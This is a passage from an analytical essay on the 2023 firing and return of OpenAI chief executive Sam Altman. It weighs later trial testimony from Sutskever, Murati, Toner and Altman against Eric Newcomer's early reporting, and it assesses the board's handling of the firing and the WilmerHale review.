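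Sutskever also wrote in the memo that Altman "was pushed out from YC [Y Combinator] for similar behaviors", which he listed as creating chaos, starting lots of new projects and pitting people against each other. His source was again Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever never checked the story with Lightcap.

One of the three precedents Newcomer raised that weekend, Altman's departure from YC, had already been part of the case put to the directors. It reached them as hearsay that Lightcap had passed to Murati, and Murati to Sutskever. It also differed from the account of Newcomer's source, who said YC wanted Altman out because he was hardly there. Both versions describe a distracted president, but neither accuses Altman of lying to YC. By May 2024 Toner was defending the board's judgment by citing press reports, published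 after OpenAI fired Altman, that YC had fired him too. She added that Loopt's managers had twice asked their board to fire him. Because Newcomer and the directors both cite YC, a reader could mistakenly count the episode twice.

### Murati's testimony

Much of the memo came from Murati, so her sworn account matters more than Sutskever's on many points. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the DSB (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she said "No" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She also said that by the fall of 2023 Altman had "not always" been candid with her.

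A section of Sutskever's memo covered the same episode, under a heading that accused Altman of lying to Murati about the opinion of "Jason", meaning Jason Kwon of OpenAI. Sutskever had not asked Kwon about it. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. Sutskever didn't know whether the model had gone through the DSB, and he admitted that he hadn't really known whether Altman supported or opposed the review. Toner testified that OpenAI released the model without a DSB review and that Altman told the board it did not need one.

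According to a trial report that SarkariForms republished, McCauley also testified that Altman had wrongly claimed legal clearance. The report links the claim to a launch in India, which appears to be a mix-up with the earlier GPT-4 test. More people have described this incident than were there, so some of the accounts are secondhand. McCauley may have been repeating what Murati told Sutskever, whose memo she had received.

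Still, this is the best-supported false statement anyone has attributed to Altman in the affair. He made it to Murati about a specific legal opinion, and she has sworn that it was untrue. She now runs a competing AI company, but she wasn't trying to justify the firing. She testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller explanation, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). However, the board's public charge concerned Altman's communications with the board, and Murati was an executive. His statement to her supports that charge mainly by suggesting how he treated an inconvenient safety check.

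Murati's general complaint was that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". This fits the YC partner's description of Altman as "conflict avoidant", since a manager who avoids conflict can contradict himself by agreeing with whoever is in the room. Murati also said her issue with him was "Sam creating chaos", not safety.

### Altman's answer

Altman, a defendant, testified on 12 May 2026, in the third week of the trial. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, asked whether he was completely trustworthy, and after a pause Altman said, "I think so." Molo then said that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had testified under oath that Altman had lied to or misled them. Altman said that he wasn't aware of what they had said but did not agree with it. He told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

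Altman disputed that the board had fired him for lying and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

This is a denial of intent, and Altman could still have told the directors things that weren't true. It is a plausible defense for ChatGPT and perhaps for the GPT-4 approvals. It is less plausible for the legal clearance, because it is hard to see how someone could wrongly believe that lawyers had approved something unless the conversation with them was very muddled. The jury did not have to decide any of this, since it found that Musk had sued too late.

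### Newcomer's claims against the testimony

Later testimony confirms Newcomer's central report that some directors had stopped believing Altman. McCauley testified to "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Toner had used almost the same words in 2024, and she attributed the view to all four directors, where Newcomer had written "some". The evidence on whether they were right to doubt him is good for a few incidents and thin for many others.

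Newcomer was also right that the board did not fire Altman over one hidden scandal. Toner testified that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" and that there was "no one single cause". She listed problems with Altman's honesty and candor, his resistance to oversight, and complaints from two members of his inner management team. McCauley described much the same "buckets of concerns".

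Newcomer's sense that the decision had been "stewing for a while" was right about Sutskever, who had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Reuters reported from the trial that he had also discussed it with Murati "for a long time". Newcomer's description fits the other directors less well. Toner said that the decisive conversations with executives took place mostly in October 2023 and that the directors then discussed the matter for several weeks. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the directors' inexperience. He could have wanted Altman removed for a long time and still found the process rushed, but the board's phrase "deliberative review process" suggests more care than he remembered.

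The departures of Reid Hoffman, Zilis and Will Hurd mattered even more than Newcomer knew. Sutskever testified that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and that removing Altman hadn't been feasible before then. He couldn't remember who had left or why, so there is no sign that he arranged the departures.

Newcomer was less accurate when he guessed at the substance of the board's concerns. He saw "similar issues" at YC and OpenAI in Altman's side projects, drive to expand and personal fame. None of these was prominent in the reasons Toner and McCauley gave under oath. They cared more about what Altman told them and how he treated the people under him.

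The biggest omission from Newcomer's posts was the role of OpenAI's own executives. Sutskever and Murati, two of the most senior people in the company, had given the directors complaints and documents. Newcomer described a board under pressure from employees, shareholders and Microsoft, and he treated Sutskever mainly as a director who worried about existential risk. Toner did not name Sutskever or Murati in her interview, but her description fits them. She said the executives had told the board that Altman was not the right person to lead OpenAI to AGI and that there was no point in giving him feedback, and that they had "since tried to kind of minimize" what they said.

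Murati's testimony that she wanted Altman to remain is hard to reconcile with this. She may have wanted the directors to restrain him but not expected them to fire him, or she may have changed her mind when the company began to collapse. Sutskever reversed his position within days and signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return.

Newcomer's case for taking the directors seriously would have been much stronger if he had known what Murati and Sutskever said about Altman. Outside directors who met Altman at board meetings could easily have misjudged him, but the two executives worked with him every day. Newcomer could also have asked the board whether anyone had checked what they said.

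## Whether the board should have been given more time

In calling for patience, Newcomer argued both that outsiders should wait for more facts and that the directors should not bring Altman back just to end the pressure. Someone could accept the first claim and still think the directors had to settle quickly, because they could see how close the company was to losing its staff.

### From Sunday to Tuesday

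The directors were already bargaining over Altman's return on Sunday 19 November. Between early that evening and Monday morning, Altman and Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, exchanged 78 text messages, which became exhibits at the Musk trial. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes many of them. Altman wrote that Adam D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", but that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told D'Angelo it wouldn't work. Murati had already rehired Altman, and she told him that D'Angelo knew about it.

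The talks then broke down. When Altman asked Murati for a hint of how things were going, she answered, "Directionally very bad." The directors had explained their reasons to her and wanted a different chief executive in place that night. She called him "rando twitch guy", referring to Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming site Twitch. In a statement that Sunday, the board stood by the firing and blamed Altman's "lack of transparency". Altman asked Murati why, then, the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". He also offered to "just walk away if that helps".

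On Monday Microsoft announced a new research division for Altman and Greg Brockman to run, and Nadella offered to hire everyone else at OpenAI. Employees sent the directors a letter threatening to quit and join Altman and Brockman. Platformer's newsletter post that day, *OpenAI's alignment problem*, reported that more than 95 percent of the staff had signed by mid-afternoon. *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, cites Bloomberg's count of more than 700 of about 770 people.

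Murati's name came first on the letter, which complained that the directors had replaced her "against the best interests of the company". Helen Toner later testified that Murati had not wanted to stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Bloomberg reported that the directors replaced Murati once she started trying to bring Altman back. Both accounts could be true, but neither fits the letter's portrayal of Murati as a willing leader whom the board pushed aside for no reason.

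Murati had doubted that the letter would work. She told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep his "hand" off AGI. But early on Monday she texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". Scott asked, "For real this time?" Murati thought so because Ilya Sutskever had signed the letter.

Sutskever also apologized publicly that morning for his part in the firing. He confirmed at the trial that he had backtracked, Ortutay and O'Brien reported. Musk's lawyer had asked him in his deposition whether he was afraid of losing his OpenAI shares that weekend, and he said he wasn't. His signature mattered more than any other because he had supplied the memo against Altman and cast one of the four votes.

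The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday 21 November. Altman and Brockman would return to their jobs but not to the board, which would consist of D'Angelo, Larry Summers and Bret Taylor as chair. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* quotes sources who said Altman's side had originally demanded that every director resign. By holding out for a few days, the directors kept D'Angelo on the board, gave the departing members a say in choosing new ones, and secured an independent investigation. Taylor was an easier compromise than he might have seemed, because the old board had already talked to him about joining.

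The directors resisted for a while and got better terms than they would have by giving in on Saturday, which somewhat supports Newcomer's second claim.

### The exit Newcomer had feared

By Monday Altman could have left with Brockman and the staff, much as Newcomer had warned, but to a new division of Microsoft instead of an independent company. Newcomer hadn't foreseen that, and it makes his point about Altman's "unilateral authority" less convincing, because Altman would have had a boss who answered to a conventional board with shareholders to please. But no nonprofit would have had the power to remove him.

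Altman never had to go to Microsoft. "We didn't lose a single employee," he wrote to the staff in a message that OpenAI published with the announcement of his return. But the threat was enough to change who governed the company. Three of the four directors who had fired him left the board, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on it. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, report that Shivon Zilis testified she was terrified when Nadella said Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she took to mean complete control. That overstates Microsoft's power, since it had no vote, but it could give OpenAI's staff somewhere else to work, which the directors could not counter.

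Newcomer's warning also counts against his advice. If the staff might leave with Altman, every day the board held out made their departure more likely. He said he hoped it wouldn't happen, but he offered the directors no way to prevent it.

### Whether OpenAI could have survived a longer wait

Murati has made the strongest claim that the board could not have been given more time. In a June 2026 interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg, *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026), she described what would have happened if she hadn't acted: "I think quite likely OpenAI would have imploded." She had similarly testified that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

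Murati has a reason to believe this, because it explains her change of sides. She also helped create the danger she describes. The company was going to fall apart because its employees would leave, and her name was first on the letter threatening that. Signing a letter is easier than resigning, and some of the 700 would probably have stayed. But Microsoft was offering everyone a job, and losing even half of them would have been ruinous. OpenAI was also losing a great deal of money. A former employee described it to Platformer as "a money incinerator", and investors probably wouldn't have put in more while the staff were leaving.

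Executives gave the directors the same warning in person, saying that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but at the time his answer was "definitely" no.

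Toner's remark is easier to defend than it sounds, because a director who could never imagine closing OpenAI would be putting the company ahead of its mission. But by Monday, refusing to bring Altman back would have led to much the same people building much the same systems at Microsoft, without a nonprofit over them, rather than to closure. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably prefer Altman back at OpenAI with a new board and an investigation pending. Newcomer had objected to settling "just to escape intense public pressure", which is a different reason.

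In a Wall Street Journal interview that December, quoted by Fortune (2023), Toner said the goal had been "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". Holding out until the researchers left would have defeated that goal.

Bringing Altman back did not fix what Murati had complained about. Robertson and colleagues reported her testimony that he continued to put off controversial decisions and tell people what they wanted to hear. She left OpenAI in September 2024.

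### Why the directors said so little

The case for waiting was that the directors had evidence nobody else had seen. Some employees might have hesitated to sign the letter if they had read Sutskever's memo. Instead, they were told what the firing was not about. OpenAI's chief operating officer ruled out malfeasance on Saturday, and on Sunday Shear said the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". Platformer wrote that the combined effect was "to all but exonerate Altman".

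OpenAI's executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said they would quit otherwise, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Even then the directors were reluctant to give their reasons.

The board was unprepared partly because it acted in haste. Platformer's sources said that once the directors had a majority, they felt they had to act before Altman found out and mobilized his allies. They were probably right about his allies, but they made no plan for what to tell 770 stunned employees.

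Murati's position was probably another obstacle. The directors had put her in charge, and much of their evidence had come from her. Publishing it would have exposed her as a source to the staff she now had to lead, most of whom wanted Altman back. Murati could have spoken up herself, but Toner said that she was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and didn't realize "that she was the wind". Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested in telling her team" how much her conversations with the directors had mattered.

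The directors may also have worried about lawsuits. Toner told the Journal that the company had used an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman. The evidence was awkward to publish too, because Altman's allies could have quickly attacked the secondhand parts of the memo.

A few more days would probably not have changed this. The directors had strong reason to give an example on Sunday, when they were losing the company, but their statement that day didn't include one. Toner waited six months to describe specific incidents at length, and Sutskever's memo came to light through Musk's lawsuit. Newcomer was right that outsiders lacked the facts, but they would have had to wait years for them, and OpenAI's employees had to decide that week whom to work for.

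More time might have helped if Murati had used it to tell her colleagues what she had told the directors. She later said there "wasn't any transition plan" and that little thought had gone into transparency or "bringing the team along". In hindsight, she would have pushed harder for information, according to The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*.

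The directors could have made better use of their weeks of discussion before the firing. Sutskever testified that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". The directors could have questioned the people named in the memo and written an explanation that protected their sources. They could also have put the charges to Altman, though that would have risked the fight they were trying to avoid. After firing him, they were trying to do this work while their staff deserted them.

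### The WilmerHale review

The investigation that the directors had secured in the deal began on 8 December 2023. Taylor and Summers, as a special committee of the new board, hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine Altman's firing and his and Brockman's removal as directors. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. They examined the management and governance complaints that the old board had received and others they found themselves.

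OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings on 8 March 2024. The law firm found that "a breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman had led to the firing, and that the board's public statement had accurately given its reasons. The firm also found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns" about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers or business partners.

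The summary is more critical of how the directors carried out the firing. They acted on "an abridged timeframe", without notifying key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. They expected the firing to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

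That last phrase means only that the directors were not obliged to fire Altman. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board as law firm’s review rips*, took it to mean that the board should not have fired him. That goes further than the summary, since many dismissals are reasonable without being compulsory. The finding about the board's statement is similarly limited. It establishes that the directors gave their real reasons, but the summary does not address whether Altman had misled them.

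Toner's later testimony and the summary don't necessarily conflict on safety. A director can lose trust in a chief executive over bad information about safety processes without thinking that any particular product is dangerous.

OpenAI never published the full report. As Gerut pointed out, the summary doesn't explain where the loss of trust came from. It describes no incidents and doesn't report what the witnesses said. Taylor and Summers, who commissioned the review and released the summary, owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. The findings may still be right, and several of them favor the old board, but outsiders can't check what the committee left out.

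The new board used the review to close the matter, declaring full confidence in Altman and Brockman and returning Altman to the board. It also strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline, which suggests that it saw some weaknesses in the old arrangements. Taylor told reporters that the firing had been "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). He added that the review had found that the old board "acted in good faith", a point in the old directors' favor that is missing from the written summary.

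In May 2024, Toner and Tasha McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine, citing the review's finding on safety against them. Zilis also criticized the review at the Musk trial two years later. She testified that what concerned her "more than anything else" about the aftermath was that the firm had not told the public what really happened.
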